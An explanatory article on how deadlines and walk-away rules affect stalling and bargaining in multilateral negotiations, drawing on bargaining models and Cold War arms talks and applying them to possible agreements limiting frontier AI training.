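# Deadlines and walk-away rules in multilateral negotiations on AI

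## What stalling, deadlines and walk-away rules are

Multilateral negotiations are talks in which several states try to agree on common rules, for example on weapons, trade, emissions or disease. Many run for years, which may suit some participating states because the activity under discussion usually continues in the meantime. Negotiators have two tools against such delay. A deadline is a date fixed in advance after which the talks end or their terms change. A walk-away rule is an announced commitment to leave the talks and take a stated action if the other parties have not met given terms by a given date.

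Deadlines and walk-away rules are much older than artificial intelligence (AI). They matter for AI because researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the development of the most capable systems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the conditions under which such an agreement might loosen or lapse. How to end the talks that precede an agreement is a separate, earlier problem.

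### A bargain in numbers

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates bargaining with a house sale. Aruna will sell her house for no less than £50,000, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000 for it. Each figure is a walk-away point, the worst deal that person would accept rather than leave. Any price between the two makes both better off, so they are bargaining over how to divide a surplus of £20,000. If they are equally impatient, Muthoo expects them to split it evenly and settle at £60,000.

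Now a second buyer makes Aruna a fixed offer of £55,000. This is her outside option, meaning what she can get by choosing to leave the talks, and it raises her walk-away point to £55,000. Muthoo argues that she and Mohan will still settle at £60,000, because Mohan knows that she would not give up a £60,000 sale for a £55,000 one and can ignore the threat. If they instead split the difference between £55,000 and £70,000, the price would rise to £62,500. On Muthoo's account, an outside offer raises the price only if it is above £60,000, and Mohan then need only match it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested both predictions in the laboratory in *An outside option experiment*, and the prediction that unattractive outside options do not affect the price did well against the conventional split.

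The disagreement outcome is a broader idea. It is what each party gets if the talks end without a deal, whoever or whatever ends them. In the sale as it stands, Aruna would sell to the second buyer and Mohan would keep his money. Muthoo also describes a version without the second buyer, in which the talks may be ended by an event neither of them chose, a jump in the housing market. Aruna could then sell elsewhere at a profit of £3,000, and Mohan could buy elsewhere at a gain of £7,000. Neither will accept a smaller gain today, so the range of possible prices shrinks to between £53,000 and £63,000.

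Walk-away points therefore change with people's beliefs about their alternatives. *Words of War*, a study of negotiation during wars between states, gives the example of an artist who needs $500 for a painting but rejects $750, confident that another client will pay $1,000. When no such client appears, the artist will accept $500, or even less.

### Stalling, slow work and talks with no possible deal

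Muthoo also distinguishes the inside option, which is what a party receives while the talks continue. For Aruna, it is the pleasure of living in her house. An inside option would give her a reason to stall if, for example, Mohan also paid her £1,000 a month to keep the house off the market while they talked, and the second buyer was willing to wait.

If Aruna agrees today at £60,000, she gains £10,000 over her own valuation. If she leaves today, she gains £5,000. If she talks for a year first, she gains £22,000 by agreeing at the same price, or £17,000 by leaving. Delay pays her more than agreeing or leaving now, and stalling here means prolonging talks for that reason. She can stall even though a deal is possible, because the £60,000 price that suits both sides today will suit her just as well next month.

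Talks can take just as long without anyone stalling. Even when every party wants to finish sooner, delegations need time to work out definitions and inspection procedures and to clear each draft with their capitals. There may also be no deal that all parties would accept. If the second buyer had offered £75,000, no price would have satisfied both Aruna and Mohan, however sincerely they tried to agree. With many states, the range of acceptable terms has to suit every state whose signature the agreement needs, so it can easily be empty even if most pairs of states could reach a deal.

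In principle, the cases differ in what would happen if someone offered each party a finished text today, on terms it could accept. A sincere party would sign it, while a stalling party would find a reason to keep talking. Where no deal is possible, nobody could write such a text. Stalling also differs from a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both sides and each waits for the other to concede.

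*Words of War* distinguishes sincere talks, which aim at an agreement, from insincere ones, which at least one party uses for some other purpose, such as gaining time or deflecting blame. The Russo-Polish War of 1919–20 had both. In July 1919 the two sides met to look for a peace, failed, and arranged to meet again in secret the next month, which they had little reason to do unless they wanted a settlement. In August 1920, when they met in Minsk during the battle for Warsaw, each side made demands it expected the other to reject, because both wanted to see how the battle would go. Those talks collapsed within a week. So neither the length of talks nor their failure shows whether a party is stalling, and the same governments can be sincere one year and not the next.

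Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv (2013), in *False Negotiations*, studied the kind of insincerity closest to stalling. They define a false negotiator as one who gains by dragging out the talks until some outside change improves its position, and who needs to keep the talks alive because a breakdown would hurt it. In each of 19 pairs of students, one acted for a high-tech company and the other for a government agency. The company wanted a permit to expand its plant, a grant of $400 million and freedom from a rule on hiring local workers. The pairs negotiated by instant message in three 20-minute sessions over a week. In nine pairs, the company's negotiator also learned that the official on the other side was about to retire and that the successor would be more generous. Those negotiators' payoffs made an agreement now worse than an impasse, and a break-off by the government worst of all.

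Two of those nine pairs reached agreement, against nine of the ten in which the company was sincere. The government's side noticed little. When asked to rate from one to five how far their partner wanted "no agreement at all", the players who had faced false negotiators answered 2.22 on average and the others 2.00, a difference well within chance. They did find the false negotiators more irritating, on all 14 scales. The sample is tiny, the players were students typing to one another, and experienced diplomats might detect insincerity better. Still, the false negotiators said they wanted a deal more than twice as often as the sincere ones did, so such statements are poor evidence of sincerity.

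Aruna profits from delay by collecting something every month, while the company profits by waiting for a better moment. A state in arms talks may be doing both at once, building weapons during the talks and expecting to bargain from a stronger position later. Some talks fail for more ordinary reasons. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that the first official US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

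### Kinds of deadline

Writers on diplomacy commonly divide deadlines into artificial ones, which a party or mediator sets as a move in the negotiation, and practical ones, such as elections, which negotiators don't control. The diplomacy scholar Geoffrey Berridge writes that artificial deadlines "are not deadlines at all" unless someone ties them to a date that matters for other reasons. In *Time to Agree*, a thesis on time pressure in peace negotiations, Pinfari (2010) disagrees, arguing that both kinds work through negotiators' belief that the date is real, and that an artificial date can be as effective as a practical one if the party that set it has credibly committed itself.

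The two-way division also combines three questions that a designer of talks has to decide separately: who sets the date, who can move it, and what happens when it passes. The examples below, most of them Pinfari's, differ on all three.

| Deadline | Who sets it | Who can move it | What happens when it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target date in a framework agreement, such as the three years within which Israel and the Palestinians were to open final-status talks under the first Oslo accord | The parties | The parties, by agreement | Nothing automatic, though the whole process may collapse |
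| Scheduled end of a summit | The hosts and participants | The same people, usually by a few days | Delegations go home |
| Expiry of a ceasefire | An earlier agreement between the parties | The parties, by renewal | Fighting may resume |
| End of a government's authority to negotiate | Domestic law | The national legislature | Its negotiators can no longer commit the state |
| National election, as in Ecuador in May 1996 during its border talks with Peru | Domestic law | Nobody at the table, as a rule | A new government may change its team or withdraw |
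| Opening of another conference on the same subject | Outside states or organisations | Its organisers | Bargaining may shift to the other forum |

A deadline is hard if the parties cannot move it and soft if they can extend it. The expiry date of a ceasefire is often soft, even though war may follow if it passes. India and the Naga rebels had to renew their ceasefire of August 1997 every two or three months. Each renewal gave them an occasion to discuss a full settlement, but those discussions failed in 1998. In Niger, by contrast, the ceasefire clauses between the government and Tuareg rebels expired on 9 April 1995, and the two sides concluded a comprehensive peace agreement six days later. Pinfari credits the expiry with creating the urgency.

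Talks can continue on different terms after a deadline passes. For instance, an offer may be withdrawn or a fallback rule may take effect. A deadline for talks is different from a time limit in the resulting agreement. Finke discusses an agreement that limits AI development for a set period, after which the signatories hold a conference and vote on extending the limit.

### A date, a threat, and the two together

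Suppose Aruna and Mohan begin on 1 January. Mohan says he would like to finish by 31 March, but will keep paying the monthly fee if they haven't. Aruna's sums do not change, and she can let the date pass because missing it has no consequence.

Suppose instead that he sets a consequence but no date, warning that he will stop paying and look elsewhere if she keeps him waiting. The warning may worry her, but on any given day she can reckon that he will probably stay for another month, which is worth £1,000 to her. There is no particular day on which she must decide.

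Together, a deadline and a walk-away rule remove Aruna's gain from delaying past the date, which neither does alone. Mohan announces that on 31 March he will stop paying the fee and leave for good unless they have signed at £60,000. By that evening Aruna has received £3,000 whatever she decides, and she must choose between a further £10,000 from Mohan and £5,000 from the second buyer. She still has no reason to settle in January, because waiting until the last day earns her the fees. This is a simple case of the deadline effect, the bunching of agreements just before the date. It is harder to say whether she should believe him, because on 1 April Mohan would still rather buy her house than go without one.

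Scholars of coercion draw the same distinction. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George and Simons write that a full ultimatum has three components: a specific demand, a time limit for compliance and a threat of punishment. Governments often leave one out. In what George and Simons call the gradual turning of the screw, a government threatens to raise the pressure step by step but conveys no urgency about when the opponent must comply. They consider the ultimatum starker, but caution that its form does not determine whether it will work and that pressing an opponent for time also carries risks.

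A walk-away rule, like an ultimatum, has a demand, a date and a consequence. With a walk-away rule, though, the consequence is that the party will leave and do something it has specified, which need not hurt anyone. For example, a group of states might announce that they will sign a narrower agreement among themselves if the full conference has not agreed by a certain day. The other states then have to decide whether they would rather be part of that agreement.

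### Frontier training and computing power

An AI developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through it on specialised chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Training the strongest models takes many thousands of chips in large data centres, running for weeks or months. Frontier training means training models at least as capable as the strongest existing ones.

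Most proposals for an agreement rely on controlling hardware, because chips, buildings and power lines are physical, while a model's capability can't be seen from outside a building. Finke assumes a version that caps the computing power a developer may use to train a model. Inspectors can find a large data centre with current methods, but they might miss a facility the size of a single rack of machines, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out. A state could also obey the cap and still make progress, since better data and algorithms let developers get more out of the same hardware. A designer of talks should therefore expect computing power to make frontier training only partly observable.

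The United States and China matter most, and Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead. Talks among many states often last longer than that. Building new capacity takes a comparable time. By Finke's figures, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest plan for one that would draw a gigawatt allows 12 months.

A few months' lead is valuable because of what the models can do. Singer notes that by May 2026 American models had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to be able to do the same soon. Whoever has such a model first can, for a while, use it to repair their own systems or attack someone else's. Governments would worry about cheating for the same reason, and the response window, the time a state has to react after a rival secretly breaks a limit, could also be months.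 If one side stopped training during a year of talks and the other did not, their positions could reverse. If both continued, the models under discussion might no longer matter by the end.

### The question in testable form

Compared with open-ended talks on the same subject, a fixed end date combined with a walk-away rule could change whether the parties reach a deal, how soon they reach it, its terms and how long it lasts. These effects can conflict. A deadline may hurry the parties into a thin agreement that they would have improved with another six months, or one that collapses a year later. Muthoo distinguishes the efficiency of a bargain (whether the parties reach one, and after how much costly delay) from its distribution (who gets what). Pinfari measures peace agreements by breadth, the share of the disputed issues that they settle, and by duration. Counting signed agreements would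 miss most of these differences. It would score Sudan's Machakos Protocol of 2002 and the Bougainville Peace Agreement of 2001 equally, although the first laid down procedures for further negotiation and the second dealt with the short- and long-term issues behind the conflict.

Comparing talks with and without deadlines is also difficult because, as Pinfari observes, mediators tend to use deadlines when talks are already deadlocked. Talks with deadlines may therefore fail more often even if the deadlines help, much as patients in intensive care die more often than patients on an ordinary ward. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides who gets a deadline, but they involve small stakes and usually only two players.

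A deadline can end the stalling without producing a deal, if the date passes and the sincere parties leave as they said they would. This may be an improvement for a state that the delay was harming. For a state that wanted frontier training limited everywhere, whether it is an improvement depends on what the other parties do next.

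## Finding out why the talks are slow

A deadline reduces some kinds of delay and makes others worse, so the designers of talks need to know why the talks are slow before setting one. Parties may be holding out for better terms, or they may not know what the others would accept. They may want something from the talks other than an agreement, or the subject may be hard. Long talks usually have more than one of these causes.

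### Holding out for better terms

Suppose two states have narrowed their dispute to two possible treaties. Both would accept either treaty over none, but each prefers a different one. A treaty is worth 60 to the side whose terms prevail and 40 to the side that concedes. Each side loses 2 for every month without a treaty, so they are in a war of attrition.

A side that concedes now gets 40. If it holds out for another month it pays 2, and it gains an extra 20 if the other side gives in first. That gamble is fair when the chance of the other side giving in is one in ten, since a tenth of 20 is 2. If the chance were higher, holding out would be the better choice, and if it were lower, conceding would be. When the two are in balance, each side concedes at a rate of

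cost of delay ÷ prize = 2 ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.1 a month.

Either side can end the contest by conceding, so the two rates add up to 0.2 a month and the expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 months. Each side has an even chance of prevailing. On average it gets a treaty worth 50 and loses 10 to the delay, which leaves 40, the same as if it had conceded on the first day. Together the two sides lose 20 to the delay, which equals the amount they were contesting.

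Now suppose each side loses only 0.2 for each month of delay. Each side then concedes at a rate of 0.01 a month, so the expected wait is 50 months and each side's expected loss from delay is still 10. The chance that both are still holding out after a year is about 79%, compared with 9% when the monthly loss was 2. Reducing the monthly loss therefore lengthens the talks without reducing the total that each side loses on average.

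*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) used this model to argue that states bargain harder over treaties when they expect to deal with one another for a long time. This challenged the view of many scholars that such states cooperate more easily because each can punish the other later for cheating. Fearon accepts that the prospect of punishment helps states cooperate, but holds that the same long future also makes them bargain harder.

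In his argument, states first bargain over which treaty to adopt and then enforce it. He starts with enforcement. Each state could gain for a while by cheating, until the other noticed and stopped cooperating too. A state will comply if it values that short-term gain less than the cooperation it would lose. Compliance is therefore easier to sustain when states care a lot about the future and when they detect cheating quickly.

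Next, Fearon considers how states that know this would bargain. They have a contest only if both treaties would last. If they expect both to fail, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and a state may as well hold out for ever or sign something it doesn't intend to honour. If only one would hold, there is nothing to bargain over.

The prize in that contest is the difference in value between the two treaties, added up over the whole time they would be in force, so a longer-lasting treaty means a bigger prize. In the example above, if the treaty lasted twice as long and the gap between winning and conceding grew from 20 to 40, while each side still lost 2 per month of delay, each side would concede at half the rate and the expected wait would double to 10 months. States that value the future highly also lose little by signing a year later, which gives them another reason to hold out.

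In Fearon's own example, the better terms are worth 20% more than the worse ones, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the version of the contest with the most delay, his formula then gives about a 63% chance of agreement within a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the chance falls to about 39%, and the average wait rises from one year to two. By this reasoning, a permanent cap on frontier training would be harder to negotiate than a two-year cap, even if every government trusted the inspectors.

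The evidence for this is only suggestive. Fearon points out that border disputes, which states expect to settle for good, often last for decades, while finance ministries agree quickly on joint action to steady a currency. He says he could not test the prediction systematically, because it is hard to measure how much a government discounts the future. His best historical case is the early arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles knew that the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first.

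The model also assumes that only two treaties are available. In the example, the obvious compromise would be 50 each. In bargaining models where the parties can propose any split and know each other's position, they usually agree at once. Fearon defends the assumption by arguing that states often find it hard to produce compromise offers, since each new offer has to satisfy ministries and interest groups at home. He also shows that similar standoffs can occur even when the parties can propose any split, if they are unsure about one another.

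This is the kind of delay that a deadline is most likely to end, because it limits how long anyone can wait for the other side to tire. But the parties have to believe the deadline is real. Fearon found that trade negotiators' self-imposed deadlines did little to draw out their final offers. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the American president's negotiating authority expired. The government had not asked Congress to extend it. In the Uruguay Round two decades later, Congress did extend the authority, and the negotiators let such deadlines pass three times while the United States and the European Community fought over farm subsidies.

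In talks among many states, a state that holds out also risks the others signing without it. When Britain slowed the negotiations on the Single European Act, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free-trade area of their own. Fearon expects this threat to work mainly on states that aren't essential to an agreement. It would do little to hurry the United States or China in talks on frontier training, because an agreement that lacked either one would be nearly worthless.

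### Not knowing what the others will accept

In the example so far, each side knew how much the other lost from delay. In Fearon's second version, each state knows its own loss from going without a treaty, a number between 1 and 2, but knows only that the other's loss lies in the same range. The states that lose least from delay then hold out longest. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a state with a loss of 1.9 would plan to give in after about six months, one with a loss of 1.5 after four years, and one with a loss of 1.1 after 17 years.

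Although delay is wasteful, each side learns from it how strong the other really is. Any government can say it is in no hurry, but one that finds delay painful won't keep pretending otherwise for years.

When hidden information is the main reason talks are slow, a deadline may help or hurt. It may draw out final offers that the parties were holding back. It may also arrive before they have learned enough about each other, so that each leaves believing the other would have given in, even though a treaty that suited both was available. A deadline may also fail to reveal a party's real position, because a party that bluffs about its patience can bluff about its willingness to leave. It therefore makes sense to get more of this information shared before setting a hard date, for instance by exchanging data or by letting a mediator hear each side's walk-away point in confidence.

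### Talks kept up for their side benefits

Some governments negotiate for reasons that have little to do with the treaty. Iklé, in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), called this negotiating for side effects, such as keeping a channel open to an adversary, gathering intelligence, deceiving the other side, making propaganda, impressing third countries and putting off the use of force. A government can want these things as well as an agreement or instead of one.

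According to Fearon, Dulles cared more about winning public opinion through arms control talks in the 1950s than about limiting arms. He backed President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" plan for mutual surveillance flights largely to deflect calls for disarmament from allies and the public, while the United States pursued an arms race it was winning.

Later work, including *Words of War* and the experiment by Glozman and colleagues, has focused on parties that negotiate with no intention of agreeing. The company in that experiment was waiting for a friendlier official to take over. A government that negotiates for side effects need not be waiting for anything, because it may be content for the talks to continue as they are.

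Such a government is in the same position as Aruna with her monthly fee. If it loses 2 a month from delay but gains 3 from the talks, perhaps because they quiet its critics at home, it benefits from continuing even when the other side offers it the treaty worth 60. A sincere opponent who tries to end such talks by making concessions will give up 20 and get nothing in return.

Fearon describes a related case in which governments believe that nobody could enforce a treaty. They may still hold talks and sign vague commitments for political purposes. They may also hold talks about how to make enforcement possible, which are useful but hard for outsiders to distinguish from the first kind.

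A hard deadline can end talks of this kind, and the stalling party's benefit ends with them. But the deadline may not produce a treaty. The stalling party will sign only if it prefers the treaty to having neither treaty nor talks, and a party that came for propaganda may not prefer it. The stalling party also has good reason to oppose a deadline, and it can block one in a body that decides by consensus.

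### Work that takes time

Fearon says bargaining is only one source of delay. He also lists the complexity of subjects such as the law of the sea, disagreements among scientists about what a policy would do, and the time leaders need to build support at home.

Nuclear arms control offers a clear case of a technical obstacle. For six years the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how many inspections the Soviets would allow on their territory or how inspectors would carry them out. In 1963 they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without sending inspectors. The limits on missiles and missile defences that they agreed in 1972 also depended on monitoring from a distance, by reconnaissance satellites that had come into use in the early 1960s, so a deadline in 1958 could not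 have made those limits verifiable.

A deadline can still help with such problems by pushing negotiators to settle what they can already verify and leave the rest for later. But it can also lead them to cover an unsolved problem with vague wording. For limits on frontier training, a short deadline would favour an agreement that covers large data centres and leaves small hidden facilities for later.

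### Fifteen years in Vienna

All four causes were present in the talks on conventional forces in Europe. In October 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks in Vienna to discuss cutting their armies in Central Europe. These talks had no fixed end date and closed in February 1989 without an agreement. New talks opened there five weeks later and produced a treaty in 20 months. Because the new talks acquired an end date, comparing the two looks like a test of whether deadlines work.

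*Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes the original dispute, which was about terms. NATO wanted each alliance to cut to about 700,000 ground troops. By NATO's count, the Pact had 925,000 in the area and NATO had 777,000, so the Pact would have had to cut about three times as many. The Pact wanted both sides to cut by the same percentage, around 17%, which on NATO's figures would have left it with about 120,000 more troops than NATO.

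In 1976 the Pact reported that it had 805,000 ground troops, over 150,000 fewer than Western estimates. In 1978 it accepted the common ceiling, provided that NATO accepted its figures. The ceiling would require it to remove about 105,000 troops by its own count, or about 255,000 by NATO's. The dispute about counting was therefore also about who would give up more. Eastern delegates called the data issue a tactic for putting off serious discussion.

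They may have had a point, because the talks were useful to the West as they stood. Brady writes that nobody who helped prepare them expected early and significant cuts. In Washington, Senator Mike Mansfield was leading a campaign to bring American troops home from Germany, and the Nixon administration could reply that it made no sense to withdraw them unilaterally when it might trade them for Soviet reductions in Vienna. The Soviets had agreed to the talks in exchange for a separate conference on European security and cooperation, which they wanted much more. Bluth later studied newly opened Eastern archives and found that the Eastern side also hoped to keep its military advantages while constraining West Germany's forces.

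Concessions from both sides didn't produce an agreement. According to Brady, the East had conceded three of the four main issues in principle by 1981. The Federation of American Scientists' *CFE Chronology* shows that in December 1985 NATO offered to postpone the question of troop numbers and begin with small cuts of 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet soldiers. The continued deadlock is what one would expect if the parties valued the talks for their side effects, but it isn't proof, because NATO's offer also included 30 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union had never yet signed a multinational agreement that let inspectors onto its territory.

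FAS adds that both alliances modernised their weapons during the talks. When the talks closed, a British minister told the House of Lords that they had produced no agreement but had increased mutual understanding and brought views closer on some principles (Hansard, 1989). That may be fair, but it was a modest result for 15 years of negotiation.

### The 1990 treaty and the end date

The new talks, on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, had two target dates. At a NATO summit in May 1989, President Bush said agreement should be possible in six months to a year, but a year later the negotiators had not reached one. In December 1989, Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to finish the treaty by the end of 1990 and sign it at a summit, which the French government arranged for 19 November in Paris. Bush said he would stay away if the treaty was not ready, and the negotiators finished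 it in time for the summit.

The last weeks showed the usual signs of a deadline effect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Negotiators Hustle to Tie Up Loose Ends* (1990), diplomats and officers were working day and night by September. In October the two sides still disagreed about how to count the sites open to inspection. In an interview published with FAS's *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations*, the American negotiator Lynn Hansen describes turning his New York hotel room into a small conference room and writing out the final inspection rules there with his Soviet counterpart.

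Within one set of talks, the negotiators missed the date that had nothing attached to it and met the one tied to a summit and a threat not to attend. This is better evidence that deadlines work than the contrast with the earlier talks. But it is only one case, and by the autumn of 1990 the negotiators had also had longer to finish.

The change in Soviet policy explains more. In 1986 and 1987 Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection and conceded that the side with more weapons should make the larger cuts, which had been the main point in dispute since 1973. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for a treaty. On 23 May 1989 the Warsaw Pact proposed ceilings of 20,000 tanks and 28,000 armoured vehicles for each side, the same numbers NATO had proposed in March. Six days later Bush called for speed, citing this movement. He said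 there was no need for the five or six years Gorbachev had suggested (Los Angeles Times, *President's Text*). The central concession came before either target date and helped to bring both about.

Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to want a treaty. Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator, recalled that the country needed money for its economy and that conventional forces were very expensive, although most of the leadership opposed giving up their advantage. Then, in late 1989, the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell. The *Los Angeles Times* judged in September 1990 that events in the streets had settled the hardest parts of the treaty. *CFE Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, goes further, saying the new military balance would probably have emerged anyway.

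The end date probably determined when the treaty was concluded, and perhaps whether it took that form. Its limits applied to two groups of states that matched the two alliances, and the Warsaw Pact's military structure dissolved on 1 April 1991. A delay of six months might have forced the negotiators to rethink the whole design. But a similar end date in 1975 would probably have closed the Vienna talks early without a treaty, and left the American administration without its reply to Mansfield.

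The haste also left the compromise on inspection sites ambiguous, which caused trouble once inspections began, and left the old dispute about numbers unresolved at the signing. FAS reports that American officials estimated the gap in the new Soviet figures at 20,000 to 40,000 items of equipment. Before signing, the Soviets had moved 57,300 items east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area. Settling this and related disputes took until June 1991.

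### Telling the causes apart

What the parties do when something changes is a better guide than how they describe their own motives. The false negotiators in Glozman's experiment showed that such descriptions are not much help. The table gives the reactions one would expect if only one cause were at work.

| Cause of delay | Reaction when the other side concedes the disputed point | What speeds up the talks | Attitude to an end date |
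|---|---|---|---|
| Holding out for better terms | Signs, perhaps after asking for a little more | A rise in the cost of delay | Accepts one if it expects the other side to give in first |
| Hidden information | Replies with offers that close the gap | Evidence of what each side can bear | May accept one, but wants time to test the other side |
| Side benefits | Finds a new objection | The loss of the outside benefit | Resists one, or makes sure that it can move |
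| Technical difficulty | Welcomes it, but the problem remains | A new way to measure or inspect | Wants one that follows the work still to be done |

No single reaction is conclusive. In September 1990, Western negotiators complained that the Soviets were raising their demands on how many weapons one country could hold. "Their main card at this point is the pressure of the summit," one official said. This looked like bad faith, but the Soviets signed two months later and seem to have been using the deadline to get better terms. A new objection after each concession would be a stronger sign of stalling. To check for this pattern, a negotiator can ask a party to list in writing everything it still needs before it will sign, then offer to meet the list on condition that the party signs.

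When the problem is technical, experts from opposing delegations tend to describe it in the same way, and they can name the measurement or method that would solve it. If each country's experts find only the problems that suit their government's position, as happened with the troop counts in Vienna, the dispute is probably about terms.

Signs that a government is negotiating for side benefits often appear outside the talks. In the Vienna talks, the clearest sign was in Washington, where the administration was using the negotiations to answer the Senate. In talks on frontier AI training, the equivalent would be a government citing the talks whenever its own legislature proposes limits on AI developers, while the delegates it sends to each session have no authority to agree to anything.

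## What a fixed deadline does to bargaining

In open-ended talks, a side that holds out today can still concede tomorrow. A hard deadline sets a point after which neither side can change its position, and both sides know from the start when it will come. This analysis assumes for now that governments would believe in the deadline, although whether they would is a separate problem.

### The last moment

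In the earlier example of two rival treaties, either treaty is worth 60 to the side whose terms prevail and 40 to the side that concedes. The talks now end at midnight on a known date. If neither side has conceded by then, each gets its disagreement outcome, *d*.

At the last moment, each side must choose whether to concede, without seeing the other's choice. Assume that if both concede, they toss a coin to pick the treaty, which gives each side 50 on average. Assume also that the two sides are alike and know each other's payoffs, and that each cares only about its own average result.

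Let *p* be the chance that the other side concedes. The two choices are then worth:

- conceding: 50*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 10*p*
- holding out: 60*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)

If each side were sure that the other would concede, both would hold out for 60. If each were sure that the other would hold out, both would concede, as long as *d* is below 40. So when nothing distinguishes the two sides, each must be unsure of the other, and the two choices must be worth the same. Setting them equal gives

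*p* = (40 − *d*) ÷ (50 − *d*).

The talks fail when both sides hold out, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)². If *d* is 0, for example, each side concedes with probability 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, so the talks fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

| Disagreement outcome (*d*) | Chance that each side concedes | Chance that the talks fail | Average result for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4% | 48 |
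| 20 | 67% | 11% | 46.7 |
| 30 | 50% | 25% | 45 |
| 40 | 0% | 100% | 40 |

These failures happen even though both sides are sincere and, in every row but the last, both prefer either treaty to none. A breakdown at the deadline is therefore weak evidence that anyone was stalling.

The better the parties would do without a treaty, the more often they fail to get one. If each side expects at least 40 without a treaty, it gains nothing by conceding to an opponent who holds out, so neither concedes. If each expects 45, for example, both end up with 45, although a coin toss would have given them 50 on average. A government confident of winning a race in frontier training is in this position, and a deadline alone will not make it concede.

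The result also depends on the two sides being alike. If everyone expects one side to give way, perhaps because it has done so before, that side does best to concede, the other does best to hold out, and the talks never fail. A deadline is riskiest between parties of similar strength with no shared idea of who should yield.

### The months before the date

The last day also affects what happens earlier. Let *d* be 0 and let each month of delay cost each side 2, as before. A side that concedes today gets 40. A side that waits for the last day gets 48 on average, less 2 for each remaining month. Waiting is therefore worth 38 with five months to go, 40 with four and 42 with three. Once fewer than four months remain, waiting is worth more than conceding, so no side concedes until the last day.

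If the whole negotiation lasts one month, each side therefore waits, loses 2 to the delay and gets 46 on average. The average falls to 44 with a two-month deadline, 42 with three months and 40 with four. While the deadline is more than four months away, the parties act as they would without one. Each concedes at a rate of 0.1 a month and can expect 40. So a deadline of four months or more leaves them no better off, on average, than no deadline.

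A fixed deadline changes when talks end. Under a 12-month deadline, about 80% of talks would end in the first eight months and none in the next four until the last day, when about 19% would end and just under 1% would fail. So 20% would last the full year, compared with about 9% without a deadline, because parties still negotiating at the eighth month stop conceding and wait for the deadline.

This makes such talks hard to judge while they are under way. In the tenth month, two delegations would have held their positions for weeks only because they were waiting for the deadline, but an observer might conclude that the deadline had failed.

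If each side loses only 0.2 a month to delay, the quiet period lasts 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 months. Any shorter deadline would bring no concessions until the last day, but it would still help both sides. A 12-month deadline would give each side 48 − 2.4 = 45.6 on average, compared with 40 from open-ended talks with an expected wait of 50 months. In this example, a deadline is therefore most useful between patient parties, who would otherwise hold out longest, even though it appears to be doing nothing for them until the last day.

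A party that stalls because it gains from each month of talks would never concede early. On the last day, though, those gains are about to end whatever it does, so if it wants the treaty at all, it faces the same trade-off as any other party.

### Hidden limits, stubbornness and optimism

The example assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2013), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information*, drop that assumption. In their model, a seller does not know how much the buyer would pay and cannot commit to holding her price. She lowers it as the deadline approaches. Some buyers accept before the deadline, starting with those who value the good most, and many of the rest accept at the deadline. A worse disagreement outcome leads to more agreements in total and a larger share of them at the deadline.

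A negotiator's final offer before a deadline depends on the disagreement outcome, which is what she gets if talks fail. Suppose Aruna, who values her house at £50,000, can make Mohan one final offer. She knows only that the most he will pay is equally likely to be anywhere between £50,000 and £70,000. A higher price earns her more if he accepts but makes acceptance less likely. Her expected gain is highest at £60,000, which he has a 50% chance of accepting. If she can sell to another buyer for £55,000 when Mohan refuses, she loses less from a refusal, so she asks for £62,500, and his chance of accepting falls to 37.5%.

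In some of those failures, a deal was possible. If Mohan's limit is £58,000 and Aruna has no other buyer, several prices would suit them both, but her final offer of £60,000 is too high. With more time, she might have discovered that it was too high.

A negotiator may also hold out because the other side might think it will never give in. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016) models talks in which each party has some chance of being obstinate, which means it always makes the same demand and never accepts less. A government bound by a parliamentary resolution might behave this way. Ordinary parties copy the obstinate ones in the hope that their opponents will yield, even though the talks could end at any moment.

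*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) describes how, under a deadline, many agreements come at the very start, few in the middle and many again near the deadline, while some talks fail. In the model, parties concede faster when delay harms them more. If the exact date of the deadline is uncertain, delay becomes more harmful as time passes, because the risk that the talks will end before the next offer keeps rising.

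A deadline can also change who gets the better terms. Without a deadline, the more patient side gets more in this model when obstinate parties are very rare. If one side discounts the future at 5% a year and the other at 10%, the patient side gets two-thirds. With a deadline, and with obstinate parties whose demands never change, patience no longer affects the split. The parties settle on the split that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement outcome, which is an even split if they are alike in other respects. So a deadline should help a less patient government, and it gives the advantage to whichever side would suffer less if the talks failed.

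The main model in "Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines" uses an uncertain deadline. *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines"* (Fanning, 2016) extends the results to cases where the deadline is known but nobody can be sure how long an agreed deal will take to complete. One example is the last day on which sports teams may transfer players, when two clubs can agree before midnight and still lose the deal because the paperwork is unfinished.

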